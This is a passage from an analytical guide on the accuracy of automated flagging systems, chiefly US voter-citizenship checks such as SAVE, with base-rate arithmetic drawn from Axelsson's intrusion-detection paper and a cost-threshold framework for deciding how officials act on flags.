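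Georgia at first cancelled an application if the applicant didn't resolve the mismatch within 40 days. Civil rights groups sued in 2016, alleging that the state had cancelled about 35,000 applications in three years and that about 64% of them came from Black applicants. The state settled, but a 2017 law brought the policy back with a 26-month deadline. By October 2018, more than 53,000 applications were on hold. An Associated Press analysis found that nearly 70% of them came from Black applicants, in a state whose population was about 32% Black.

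If applicants had the same racial make-up as the population, which they may not have, those figures would mean that Black applicants were about five times as likely as others to be on hold ((70/32) ÷ (30/68) ≈ 5). The office of Brian Kemp, then secretary of state, blamed a voter registration group that had collected many paper forms from Black residents, saying the group had filled them in badly. Unlike online forms, paper forms require someone to read handwriting and type it in. That might explain the disparity, but it would not make the applicants any less eligible. People on hold could still vote if they showed suitable photo identification, so the number on hold doesn't measure how many people lost their vote.

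More than 3,000 of the applications were on hold over citizenship, often because of the same kind of old licence record that had caused errors in Texas. Days before the 2018 election, a federal judge ordered Georgia to let those people vote once they showed proof of citizenship to a poll manager. The legislature ended most other holds in 2019, and in 2022 another federal judge upheld what remained of the policy.

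### Why the errors fall on particular groups

The errors in these cases had causes that some people were much more exposed to than others, so they were not spread fairly evenly across the roll, as simple typing mistakes would be. Only someone who was once a noncitizen can have an outdated noncitizen code. People who change their surname on marriage, mostly women, are more likely to have different names in different files. Clerks are more likely to enter a name inconsistently if it has two surnames, a hyphen or several English spellings. State election chiefs warned DHS in December 2025 that SAVE could misidentify older Americans, naturalized citizens and married women who had changed their names, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

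A second check will also miss errors of this kind if its source has the same weakness. Two clerks will rarely make the same random typing mistake, but the licence agency and the Social Security Administration may both have recorded Marta as a noncitizen in 2010. Their agreement would then add almost no evidence about her status now.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose a state checks a million eligible voters, of whom 50,000 are naturalized, and its software wrongly flags 2% of the naturalized citizens and 0.01% of everyone else. The average error rate is then about 0.11%.

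| | Voters | False alarm rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizens | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Other citizens | 950,000 | 0.01% | 95 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 1,095 |

The state could truthfully report that it wrongly flags only about one in 900 eligible voters. But it wrongly flags one in 50 naturalized citizens, 200 times the rate for everyone else. They make up 5% of the voters and receive 91% of the false flags. The overall rate weights each group by its size, so the smaller the affected group, the less its error rate changes the overall rate.

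### Checks before launch

Someone planning a monitor can test for most of these faults before it flags anyone.

Whoever chooses the source data should first find out when somebody last confirmed each field and how often the fact it records changes. An immigration status recorded in 1990 is nearly useless now, whereas a date of birth doesn't go out of date. The most direct test of whether the data is current uses people whose status is known to have changed. Election staff often register new citizens at naturalization ceremonies, so a state could run a few hundred of those voters through SAVE and count how many it fails to confirm. That would take days, so it would have fitted into the two weeks of testing in 2025.

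An organisation's purpose in collecting data indicates which fields it has had reason to keep correct. A payroll office soon hears about a wrong bank account number but may never hear about a wrong emergency contact. Anyone who wants to reuse a field should first ask who would have complained if it were wrong. If nobody would have, the field needs testing, even if the organisation is otherwise careful.

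A missing field matters most when it would have cleared the person. For SAVE, that field is often the immigration number. The planners should count how many cases lack it and decide how the software will handle them, preferably by keeping "not found" separate from "found to be a noncitizen". The same seems to apply to AI monitors. The classifier that flagged Owen Reyes, the invented emergency planner, had only his messages as input. He never mentioned his job title in them, so tuning the classifier's threshold could not have supplied it.

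Measuring error by group requires a large enough sample of each group. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 eligible voters would include about 50 naturalized citizens. With a 2% false alarm rate, the chance of finding no false flags among those 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the test could easily miss the problem. A separate sample of 500 naturalized citizens would contain ten false flags on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 24,000.

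## Estimating how many flags will be wrong

An official holding a list of flagged voters needs to know the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends partly on the false alarm rate, which a test before launch can measure, and partly on how common real cases are. If real cases are rare enough, most flags will be wrong even if the monitor rarely flags an innocent person.

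### The formula for precision

Three numbers determine precision: the base rate (b), the false alarm rate (f) and the detection rate (d), which is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. Multiplying b by d gives the right flags as a share of everyone checked, and multiplying the innocent share, 1 − b, by f gives the false ones. Precision is the right flags divided by all flags:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

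For the imaginary monitor in the first section, the formula gives (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 27%, the same answer as counting its flags.

The base rate depends on who is checked and what the monitor is looking for, so equally good software can have very different precision on two jobs. Morse and colleagues point out that voters move often, whereas audits have found very few noncitizens registered to vote. About 8.7% of Americans moved in 2022. The Texas Tribune found that SAVE, the federal citizenship check, identified roughly 0.01% of about 35 million registered voters in seven states as noncitizens, even counting people it flagged by mistake. Suppose a state checked a million voters with software for each job, and both programs had a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

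| | Looking for people who moved | Looking for noncitizens |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 87,000 | 100 |
| Right flags | 78,300 | 90 |
| False flags | 913 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |

The two jobs produce about the same number of false flags. These are few compared with the 78,300 correct flags for movers, but they outnumber the correct flags for noncitizens eleven to one. A clerk who had learned to trust the software on movers would be badly misled by its list of noncitizens.

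The formula also helps in choosing what to improve. If the software found all 100 noncitizens instead of 90, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 47%.

### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

People often ignore the base rate when judging what a positive result means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic argument that this mistake matters for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

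The paper begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users, which logs a million records a day. Two intrusions are attempted each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught both intrusions would also raise about one false alarm a day, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But with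 a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right even if it caught both intrusions.

A security officer might have time to investigate 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson worried that nobody would keep doing so after finding that nearly all of them were false. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

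Axelsson compared the one-in-100,000 requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, all had false alarm rates at least ten times that limit. Some detectors that looked for known patterns of attack came close to meeting it. The evidence on anomaly detectors is limited, because it came from one report covering one statistical type of detector. Axelsson also acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate, because real figures for attempted intrusions were hard to get.

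The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson left open how much data a detector should examine before it counts as having caught or missed an intrusion. If the detector on this network judged each user's whole day, it would make about 24 decisions a day instead of 100,000. One stolen account would then give a base rate of about 4%, and a false alarm rate of 1% would be tolerable. The officer would learn less from each alarm, though, because it would point to a user's whole day rather than a particular command.

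*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is costly and that ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it analyses rules for a third option, waiting before responding. More evidence about the same event can raise precision quickly. Suppose that a second detector, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, examines each alarm from the detector with 100 false alarms a day. It would confirm both intrusions and, on average, only a tenth of a false alarm, so about 95% of the events flagged by both detectors would be real. But independence is hard to get, as shown by the two agencies that both listed Marta Silva as a noncitizen.

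A low base rate also makes a monitor's "all clear" look more impressive than it is. On Axelsson's network, an event with no alarm is almost certainly harmless even if the detector never catches anything, because 99.998% of events are harmless. Likewise, if one registered voter in 10,000 is a noncitizen, software that declared every voter a citizen would be right 99.99% of the time, and only a test on known noncitizens would show that it misses all of them.

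### The Bipartisan Policy Center's study of SAVE

In October 2026, Friedman and Orey observed in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that little was known about SAVE's accuracy, even though states were using its results to decide who stayed registered. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the study they were working on that December. The previous section's 22% figure and its description of SAVE as a useful initial screen both come from that study.

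Stella (2026) reports in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* that the center found SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and that 22% of those people were citizens. For every 10 million voters checked, that means 1,800 flags, of which about 400 are wrong. More than one in five flags is wrong even though SAVE wrongly flags only about one voter in 25,000.

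A state would want the first figure to plan how many staff it needs to handle mistakes, while a clerk needs the second to decide whether to cancel a flagged registration. The two are easy to mix up. Nissenbaum wrote that SAVE had misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens. Taken literally, that would be two million of every 10 million voters, but SAVE flagged only 1,800 people altogether.

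The number of false flags can't exceed the total number of flags. SAVE flags 0.018% of voters, so it wrongly flags at most 0.018% of them, whatever its precision. This limit doesn't help the clerk, because it would hold even if every flag on the list were wrong.

The 22% comes from four jurisdictions for which the center had detailed data. The figure of 400 comes from multiplying it by the overall flag rate, which assumes that flags elsewhere are about as reliable. That may be wrong, because a county with many naturalized citizens will probably have more false flags, and an office that keeps detailed records may also be better at discovering them. The center thought the true number of misidentifications was "likely higher". Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that SAVE can confirm the citizenship of most voters but that its noncitizen results "need to be carefully vetted with additional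 information".

The 22% figure could also change with another state's base rate. Friedman and Orey report that Utah's audit in April 2026 covered more than two million voter records and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens. If SAVE wrongly flagged one Utah voter in 25,000, it would produce about 80 false flags there. Even if it also caught all 52 confirmed or likely noncitizens, about 61% of its flags would be wrong. This hypothetical doesn't measure Utah's actual flags, but it shows why a state should be wary of borrowing the 22%.

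### What the 98% accuracy figure measures

The government has published a much more flattering number. The Washington Times (2026) reported that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, told Congress that its accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% a year earlier. This accuracy figure is the share of manual checks in which employees reached the right answer. DHS had also cut its target from 99% to 97%.

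It can't be the share of SAVE's flags that are right or describe all of SAVE's searches. States had run about 60 million voter searches since April 2025. Wrongly flagging 2% of them would have produced 1.2 million false flags, but as of March 2026 SAVE had flagged only a little over 25,000 people as potential noncitizens.

Many voter searches never reach an employee. Fair Elections Center, citing DHS documents, reports that searches using Social Security numbers skip the manual step. The government told the Supreme Court that analysts do review some of these cases, but even if so, the 98% figure applies to at most some of the searches that affect voters.

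Even for the cases that employees do check, the figure is a poor guide to precision. Suppose they check 10,000 people, of whom 100 are noncitizens. They correctly identify all 100, but wrongly call 200 of the 9,900 citizens noncitizens. Their accuracy is 98%, because 9,800 of their answers are right, yet two-thirds of the people they call noncitizens are citizens. Their accuracy would be higher, at 99%, if they called everyone a citizen.

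Rosemary Jenks, who works on policy for the Immigration Accountability Project, told The Washington Times that 98% was pretty good for a government program. She also praised E-Verify, which employers use to check new workers, alongside SAVE. The government reports that E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than two applicants in 1,000. That figure is a share of all applicants, so comparing it with the 98% can't show which system is better. To compare either system with the Bipartisan Policy Center's 22%, we would need to know how many people it flagged and how many of those flags were wrong.

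### When most flags stay unresolved

Wrong flags are hard to count even once a monitor is running, because officials often never learn whether most of the flags were correct. In Denton County, Texas, SAVE flagged 84 voters. The Texas Tribune reported that 12 of them proved they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. Nobody had established the status of the other 58.

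If all 58 were noncitizens, only the 12 flags were wrong, or 14%. If all 58 were citizens, 70 of the 84 were wrong, or 83%. In general, if w flags out of n are known to be wrong and u are unresolved, then:

w/n ≤ share of flags that are wrong ≤ (w + u)/n

The gap between the two ends of the range is u/n, the unresolved share, which was 69% in Denton. Only resolving more cases can narrow it.

Leaving out the 58 unresolved people and dividing 12 by the 26 resolved cases gives 46%. This is a fair estimate only if the unresolved people resemble the resolved ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Staff could recognise the 14 noncitizens from their own forms. A noncitizen who had ticked the wrong box would leave no such evidence, and would have little reason to answer a letter demanding proof of citizenship. Citizens could also go unresolved, because they had to receive the letter,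 open it and find their papers in time. The county's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, had a "gut feeling" that most of the flagged people were citizens, but he removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed.

ProPublica and the Tribune surveyed all 177 Texas counties with flagged voters. In the 97 that provided data and had either checked the state licence agency's records or sent notices, more than 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens. This is a minimum, because people who didn't respond might also be citizens. Clerks also did very different amounts of checking. In Moore County six of 11 flagged voters were eligible, in Erath County two of three, and in Duval County all three. These counts are too small to give reliable percentages for each county, but they suggest that the true statewide rate was well above 5%. Stella gives a later figure of more than one-fifth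 for Texas.

The published counts for Travis County conflict. The Tribune reported that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the licence agency. The Washington Times, describing a county filing with DHS, put the number at 65. The error rate is at least 11% by the first count and at least 67% by the second. Further checking after the Tribune's count could explain the difference, but neither report confirms this.

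Missouri's figures were worse. The state at first checked about 6,000 voters whom officials had some reason to suspect, rather than its whole roll. After DHS added data and the state revised its lists, the number of flagged voters fell from 691 to 133 in St. Louis County and from 74 to 33 in Boone County. If every removal from the lists corrected a mistake, at least 81% of the original flags in St. Louis County were wrong, and at least 55% in Boone County.

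Searching only among people whom officials suspect of being noncitizens may not raise precision. It raises the base rate, but these people probably include many naturalized citizens, whose old records are the main source of SAVE's mistakes. The false alarm rate would therefore rise too, perhaps by more. Because DHS kept adding data, an error rate for SAVE needs a date and a description of the voters it covers.

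### Why silence and appeals don't measure error

Officials risk overstating how accurate their flags are if they treat silence as confirmation. Doing so would drop the unresolved cases from the statistics and make Denton's flags 86% right. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, an article by FactCheck.org, gives an example from Utah, where a review ended in January 2026. Driver's licence data left the citizenship of 71,314 voters unclear, and a SAVE check cut the number to 8,836. State election staff then went through those voters' information and narrowed the list to 486 people. They wrote to all of them and got 52 replies, many from older voters who had registered before the state required a licence or Social Security number. The review confirmed one noncitizen.

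Utah's April audit found only 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens on the whole roll, far fewer than the 434 people who didn't reply. Even if all 52 had been among those 434, 88% of the group would have been neither. The audit could have missed people, and some of the 434 may have left the roll by April, but there would have to be a great many such people for not replying to be good evidence that someone is a noncitizen. Wisconsin's poll books, covered in a later section, give a direct way to find voters who ignored a notice that was wrong about them.

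Counts of successful appeals have a related problem, because they depend as much on the appeals process as on the monitor. They usually give a minimum for the number of false flags, since a successful appeal requires somebody to notice the flag, know how to contest it and have the right documents. Reviewers can also be fooled into reversing correct flags, so even this minimum could be too high.

Suppose two offices use the same monitor, and each gets 1,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong. The first office gives people 90 days to respond and helps them find documents, and appeals overturn 120 of the wrong flags. The second gives people ten days, and appeals overturn 30. Dividing successful appeals by flags gives an error rate of 12% in the first office and 3% in the second, though the true rate is 20% in both. The monitor looks more accurate in the second office only because appealing is harder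 there. Rewarding offices for having few successful appeals therefore gives them a reason to make appealing harder.

### Measuring error after launch

The most useful remedy is to pick some flags at random and investigate each one until staff know whether it is right. Texas had 2,724 flags in October 2025 and left counties to deal with all of them, which produced uneven and incomplete answers. The state could instead have drawn 200 at random and had trained staff check licence files, request naturalization records, telephone the voters and, if necessary, visit them. The staff would need to finish before anyone cancelled a registration in the sample.

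Suppose they found that 44 of the 200 were citizens, 146 were noncitizens and ten remained unresolved. The error rate in the sample would be between 22% and 27%. Sampling error adds about six points at either end, so a cautious range for all 2,724 flags would be 16% to 33%. That is far narrower than Denton's 14% to 83%, and it requires fully investigating only one flag in 14. The sample has to be random, because if staff choose the easiest cases or those that drew complaints, they will measure the error rate of only those cases.

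Investigating flags can't uncover missed cases. Investigating a random sample of unflagged people can, but the sample must be very large when cases are rare. Suppose staff investigate 3,000 unflagged voters and find no noncitizens. If one unflagged voter in 1,000 were a noncitizen, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so staff could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But a rate just below that would still mean nearly 10,000 missed noncitizens among 10 million voters, compared with at most about 1,400 correct flags on the Bipartisan Policy Center's figures. The sample therefore couldn't distinguish a monitor that catches nearly every noncitizen from one that catches about one in eight.

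Looking where real cases are likely to be is more efficient. Denton's 14 noncitizens had marked on their registration forms that they weren't citizens, and clerks in several other Texas counties found similar forms. An election office could search its files for every form with that box marked, confirm which of the people were noncitizens, and count how many of those SAVE had flagged. That would give a detection rate based on evidence that didn't come from SAVE. The rate would apply only to noncitizens who mark the box, who may be easier or harder to detect than others.

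Testers can also plant cases whose answers they already know. Axelsson describes an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which researchers inserted attacks into a simulated network. The simulation used traffic patterns from an air force base and a research institute. Even the best detector's detection rate ranged from about 20% to 90%. Detection fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

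False alarms did not rise to match, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks and left the ordinary traffic much the same. Planting an attack tests whether a monitor can detect it, but measuring a realistic false alarm rate requires equally varied innocent behaviour. For SAVE, the innocent test cases would include citizens born abroad to American parents and people who became citizens as children through a parent. USCIS told Congress that these were the most common sources of wrong answers in its manual checks. Planted cases can't be used to estimate the base rate, because the testers decide how many to plant.

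Whoever publishes the results should give a range and the counts behind it. A Census Bureau report on noncitizen voting gave neither, according to OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). Amy O'Hara, who once ran the bureau's centre for research on administrative records, warned that wrongly matching voter files to citizenship records could inflate the number of noncitizens, and complained that the report "lacks any sort of measures of variance". For Denton, an adequate statement would be: "Of 84 flags, 12 were wrong, 14 were right and 58 are unresolved, so between 14% and 83% were wrong." The county could update it as more answers came in, and readers could see whether the percentage changed because the software improved or because some of the 58 cases were resolved.

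## Choosing an action that fits the evidence

Even if Denton County knew that exactly 30% of its flags were wrong, its staff wouldn't know whether to cancel the flagged registrations, write to the voters or do nothing. The right choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, C1 the cost of acting on a wrong flag, and C2 the cost of leaving a real case alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × C1 is smaller than p × C2, which rearranges to:

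p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

| | C1 | C2 | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Acting wrongly is nine times as bad | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Missing a real case is nine times as bad | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The choice depends only on how bad a wrongful action is relative to a missed case, so nobody has to put a value on a vote. An official who insists on 90% certainty before acting is in effect willing to leave nine real cases alone to avoid one wrongful action.

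C1 and C2 are hard to estimate because a wrong entry on a voter roll does little harm until somebody tries to vote. About 78% of SAVE's flags were right in the study covered by News From The States. If keeping a noncitizen on the roll is as bad as cancelling a citizen's registration, the threshold is 50% and cancelling looks justified. But suppose half of the flagged citizens would vote in the next election and only a tenth of the noncitizens would. If an illegal ballot and a lost ballot are equally bad, C1 is 0.5 and C2 is 0.1, so the threshold rises to 83% and SAVE's flags no longer meet it. Two officials who agree about SAVE's accuracy could therefore disagree about cancelling because they have different beliefs about how often registered noncitizens vote.

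### Cancelling the older registration

In Iowa's 2012 data, Goel and colleagues found that cancelling the older registration of everyone who had two would have impeded more than 300 apparently legitimate votes for each double vote prevented. The policy is therefore justified only if one double vote is more than 300 times as bad as one impeded vote. The threshold leads to the same conclusion. Cancellation would have impeded 2,549 people who voted with their older registration, of whom only seven (0.27%) seem to have voted twice. For the threshold to be that low, C2 must be about 363 times C1.

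Such a ratio is hard to justify by the effect on election results. A double vote adds one ballot that shouldn't be counted and a lost vote removes one that should, so each changes the total by one. Because fraud is also a deliberate wrong, someone might reasonably weigh a double vote several times as heavily as a lost vote, but that is still far less than 300 times.

Supporters of the policy could more plausibly reply that not every impeded vote is lost, because some voters would have discovered the cancellation in time and registered again. If nine in ten had done so, about 254 votes would have been lost to prevent seven double votes, or about 36 for each one prevented. That is still a high ratio, but the disagreement would then be about how many voters register again in time, which an election office could measure.

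Other duplicate registrations are much safer to cancel. In *Ferreting Out Ineligible Voters is Like Climbing a Mountain* (2026), Denny Hoskins, who runs Missouri's elections as secretary of state, describes a St. Louis voter with three registrations at the same address. Cancelling two of them would not harm the voter as long as the third remained, so C1 is close to zero and modest evidence is enough to justify cancelling them.

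### "One is too many"

Politicians on both sides sometimes refuse to make the comparison. Goel and colleagues quote a Democratic state representative who opposed a voter identification law because "if even one person is disenfranchised", that is one too many. They also quote Kobach, the Kansas official who promoted Crosscheck, as believing that one case of voter fraud is too many.

Presumably neither politician wanted what their position implies when taken literally. The representative's position makes C1 infinitely larger than C2, which raises the threshold to 100%. Because no flag is completely certain, officials could never remove anyone, even people who appear to have died. Kobach's position makes C2 infinitely larger than C1, which lowers the threshold to zero. Officials would then have to cancel every registration, flagged or not, because each has some chance of being used for fraud.

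Both statements are reasonable if they mean only that each harm is serious. But an official can believe both and still not know how many wrongful cancellations to risk to stop one illegal ballot. An official who would make 20 citizens register again to stop one illegal ballot has set a threshold, which is that at least 1 in 21 flags, or about 5%, must stop an illegal ballot. Opponents can dispute the figure of 20, and auditors can check whether the flags meet the threshold.

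### Reasons to act on weak evidence

Anyone who wants a low threshold has to show that missing a real case does much more harm than one improper ballot. The most plausible arguments appeal to deterrence, public confidence and irreversible harms.

Catching one ineligible voter may prevent more than one illegal vote by discouraging others. Low counts of fraud don't refute this, since effective deterrence would also produce low counts. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that Crosscheck states may have done more than others to deter double voting. KFMO's *More Than 200,000 Voter Registrations Removed in Missouri in 2025* (2025) mentions a noncitizen who voted in November 2024 and now faces deportation. News of such a case may well make others more careful.

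But deterrence works only on people who know they are breaking a rule. The 14 noncitizens whom Denton County registered by mistake had been honest on their forms. ABC 17 News' *Local election authorities say a verification tool used in Missouri flagged citizens* describes a similar case in Miller County, which received two flagged names. The state soon withdrew one. The other was a noncitizen who had said so on the application, which the county then mishandled. Threatening voters would not have prevented these mistakes. Deterrence also weakens when officials punish the innocent along with the guilty, because obeying the law then offers less protection.

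The argument from public confidence has support from the Supreme Court, which worried in *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006) that perceptions of fraud drive honest citizens away from voting and breed distrust of government. Hoskins points out that Missourians overwhelmingly approved a 2024 constitutional amendment limiting the vote to citizens, which suggests that voters care too. If visible removals reassured millions of people, that benefit could outweigh a fair number of mistakes.

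Acting on weak flags can also create the distrust it is supposed to reduce. The Trump administration announced, based on preliminary data, that it had found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states. *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026) reports that the department later admitted the number was too high. Anyone who believed the original number had a new reason to distrust elections. The confidence of wrongly flagged citizens matters too. Zuzana Kocsisova, a St. Louis resident who became a citizen in 2019, told The Texas Tribune that the process seemed to have "done more to worry people who can vote" than to find ineligible voters. Publishing accurate counts would address the public's worry without canceling anyone's registration.

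Irreversible harm is the best of these arguments, because it gives officials a reason to act before they have finished checking. Ballots are secret, so nobody can find and remove an illegal one once it is in the box. But a citizen turned away at the polls can't vote the next day either. Since both errors can do permanent harm, the main lesson is that officials should prefer steps they can undo in time. In Texas, counties must restore a cancelled registration at once if the voter proves citizenship, even at the polls on Election Day, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). This makes a wrongful removal less harmful, at least for voters who bring proof of citizenship.

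### Matching the action to the evidence

Officials can usually choose among several actions, and a mistake does much more harm with some than with others, just as wrongly banning an AI user does more harm than wrongly sending a warning. Each action therefore has its own threshold of evidence.

| Action | Cost if the flag is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more data | Staff time | Any flag better than chance |
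| Ask the person | Worry, time, perhaps a search for documents | A flag that remains after staff check existing files |
| Temporary hold | A lost vote, if an election comes before the review ends | Strong evidence of ineligibility, and too little time to check further |
| Removal | Lost votes until the person registers again | Confirmation from the person or from a current, independent record |
| Referral for prosecution | A criminal investigation of someone who broke no law | Proof of ineligibility and evidence that the person knowingly broke the law |

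The last column follows from weighing the costs, and the law may demand more.

Officials should compare each action with the next milder one, not with doing nothing. Suppose a flag is 78% likely to be right, which may make cancelling the registration look better than ignoring the flag. If the state could instead write to the voter and wait 90 days, C2 is only the extra harm a noncitizen could do in those 90 days. With no election in that period, that harm is close to zero, so the threshold for cancelling immediately is close to 100%.

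Gathering more data can resolve many cases before anyone contacts the voter. The Texas Tribune found that at least 193 of 565 flagged voters in seven Texas counties had registered through the state's driver's licence agency, so checking the agency's proof-of-citizenship files might have cleared about a third of the list. Potter County did ask the agency and quickly learned that three of the county's nine flagged voters had proof on file.

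How hard it is for voters to confirm their citizenship depends on what officials demand. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes a letter from Denton County that gave Anthony Nel, a regular voter, 30 days to supply a document such as a passport or naturalization certificate, or lose his registration. The Texas Tribune reported that during Texas's 2019 review, another voter had two weeks to prove her citizenship and worried about traveling more than five hours to her parents' home, where she kept her certificate. The Missouri Secretary of State's *Confirmation Notice* is much easier to answer, because it gives voters 90 days and lets them return a signed statement of citizenship instead of documents.

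A dishonest noncitizen could sign that statement falsely, so it is weak protection against deliberate fraud. The form is better suited to honest mistakes, because it also lets people state that they aren't citizens and ask to come off the roll. *Registered Boone County voters sent letters questioning their citizenship status* (Patton, 2026) reports that two of the county's 33 flagged voters asked for removal. They may have been noncitizens, although a worried citizen might also ask.

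Asking flagged people to respond still leads to removals when officials treat silence as an answer. In Virginia, counties had to remove flagged people automatically if they didn't reply within 14 days. Prince William County removed 162 people this way in about a year, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Its elections director, Eric Olsen, thought the state's driver's licence form made mistakes easy because the citizenship boxes were above the title, where people could overlook them. Someone who ticked the wrong box and then missed the letter could lose their registration without anyone gathering further evidence.

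### Missouri's temporary holds

Missouri took these steps in nearly the reverse order. It barred people from voting, then corrected many of the flags, and only later wrote to the voters who were still flagged.

Missouri began fairly carefully, by checking only voters it had some reason to suspect. Hoskins writes that his power to subpoena records had lapsed in 2025, so he had to get data from other agencies. In early November 2025, a federal official warned Missouri and four other states that SAVE had wrongly flagged some citizens, and sent amended results. Missouri then gave counties lists based on the updated data. It said it would verify the flags, but told clerks to block the flagged voters from voting in the meantime. The Texas Tribune obtained the lists for seven of the state's ten most populous counties. Those lists named more than 1,200 people.

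Clerks soon recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. The second person on Boone County's list was a man county staff had helped register at his naturalization ceremony. In the city of St. Louis, the election board followed its attorney's advice and barred nobody. In December, about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls, such as having the state's revenue department share immigration information with local election offices.

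In January 2026 the state issued shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters it had flagged in error. If everyone who came off the lists was a citizen, St. Louis County's original 691 names included at least 558 citizens and at most 133 noncitizens. Barring all of them made sense only if leaving a noncitizen able to vote during the review was more than four times as bad as barring a citizen (558 / 133 ≈ 4.2). For Boone County, where the list fell from 74 names to 33, the ratio was about 1.2. Both ratios would be higher if some of the people still on the lists were citizens.

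Missouri had time to check, unlike a state in the last days before an election, when someone might defend those ratios. Clinton Jenkins, the clerk of Miller County and president of the clerks' association, agreed that the state should check citizenship. But he told ABC 17 News in early 2026, "let's pump the brakes," because the state could still do the check properly before the August primary.

Hoskins's office argued that state law lets officials change a voter's status during an investigation, such as when the voter seems to have moved. The laws it cited don't directly address citizenship. The office also overlooked a difference in consequences, since a voter listed as inactive after a suspected move can normally still vote. Hoskins told The Texas Tribune that "no system is 100% accurate", which is true, but a system with many errors can still be useful if officials respond to its flags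 with minor, reversible steps. When reporters asked whether it was a problem to bar people before verifying the flags, he called that a "good point".

At the other extreme, Boone County's clerk, Brianna Lennon, said in early 2026 that her office had done nothing to verify the people on either list, because they had all declared on their registration forms that they were citizens. Looking at the forms would catch a clerk's error like Miller County's, but not a false or mistaken declaration. Even if only a few of the 33 flags were right, a search of other records would have been worth the staff time.

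By the end of September 2026, Hoskins had written to about 1,000 flagged voters (Rivas, 2026, *Missouri can keep using disputed federal voter database to review eligibility*). His letter acknowledges that the databases may be out of date and says the state has not found the voters ineligible. If voters don't reply, the state refers their cases to the local election authority, which makes the final decision. If the state had sent such a letter in November 2025 instead of imposing the holds, citizens could have corrected the mistakes without first losing the ability to vote.

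### When a flag also goes to investigators

A state decides what happens to a registration that SAVE flags as a noncitizen's. But the flag also goes to DHS, which decides whether to investigate, so a state that only wants to send a letter may set off a criminal inquiry. PolitiFact, citing The New York Times, put the number of referrals to DHS at around 10,000 out of 49.5 million registrations checked by January 2026.

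Removing a voter from the roll and accusing them of a crime require different evidence. Falsely claiming citizenship when registering is a crime, but SAVE checks only whether someone is a citizen. A false flag would put Marta Silva, the invented voter with an outdated Social Security record, under suspicion. Correct flags would do the same to the 14 noncitizens in Denton County, who had told the truth on their forms. Other Texans told clerks that they had misunderstood the eligibility questions when they applied for driver's licences. A correct flag could justify removing a noncitizen from the roll, but it doesn't show that the person lied.

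A referral might do little harm if investigators started by reading the person's immigration file. DHS is better placed than a county clerk to do this, and Marta's file would clear her before anyone contacted her. Reading the file before making the referral would be safer still. A clerk can restore a voter's registration, as Missouri's clerks did, but cannot close a federal inquiry.

States should therefore include the risk of an investigation when they estimate the harm of a wrong flag (C1). Suppose a mistaken letter does 1 unit of harm and missing a noncitizen does 4, so that sending a letter is worthwhile when a flag is more than 20% likely to be right. If one wrong flag in ten also leads to an investigation that does 50 units of harm, C1 rises from 1 to 6 and the threshold rises from 20% to 60%.

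## Making human review a real check

Officials often defend a loose matching rule by promising that a person will check each flag before a voter loses anything. Florida made that promise in 2000, when it sent its counties a list of registered voters who supposedly had felony convictions, but it gave reviewers very little to check the list with.

### How Florida built its felon list

Florida barred people with felony convictions from voting unless the state restored their rights. After fraud in Miami's 1997 mayoral election, the legislature required the state to hire a private firm to look for ineligible voters. *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*, a report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, gives the fullest account of what followed. The commission heard testimony from officials and the firm.

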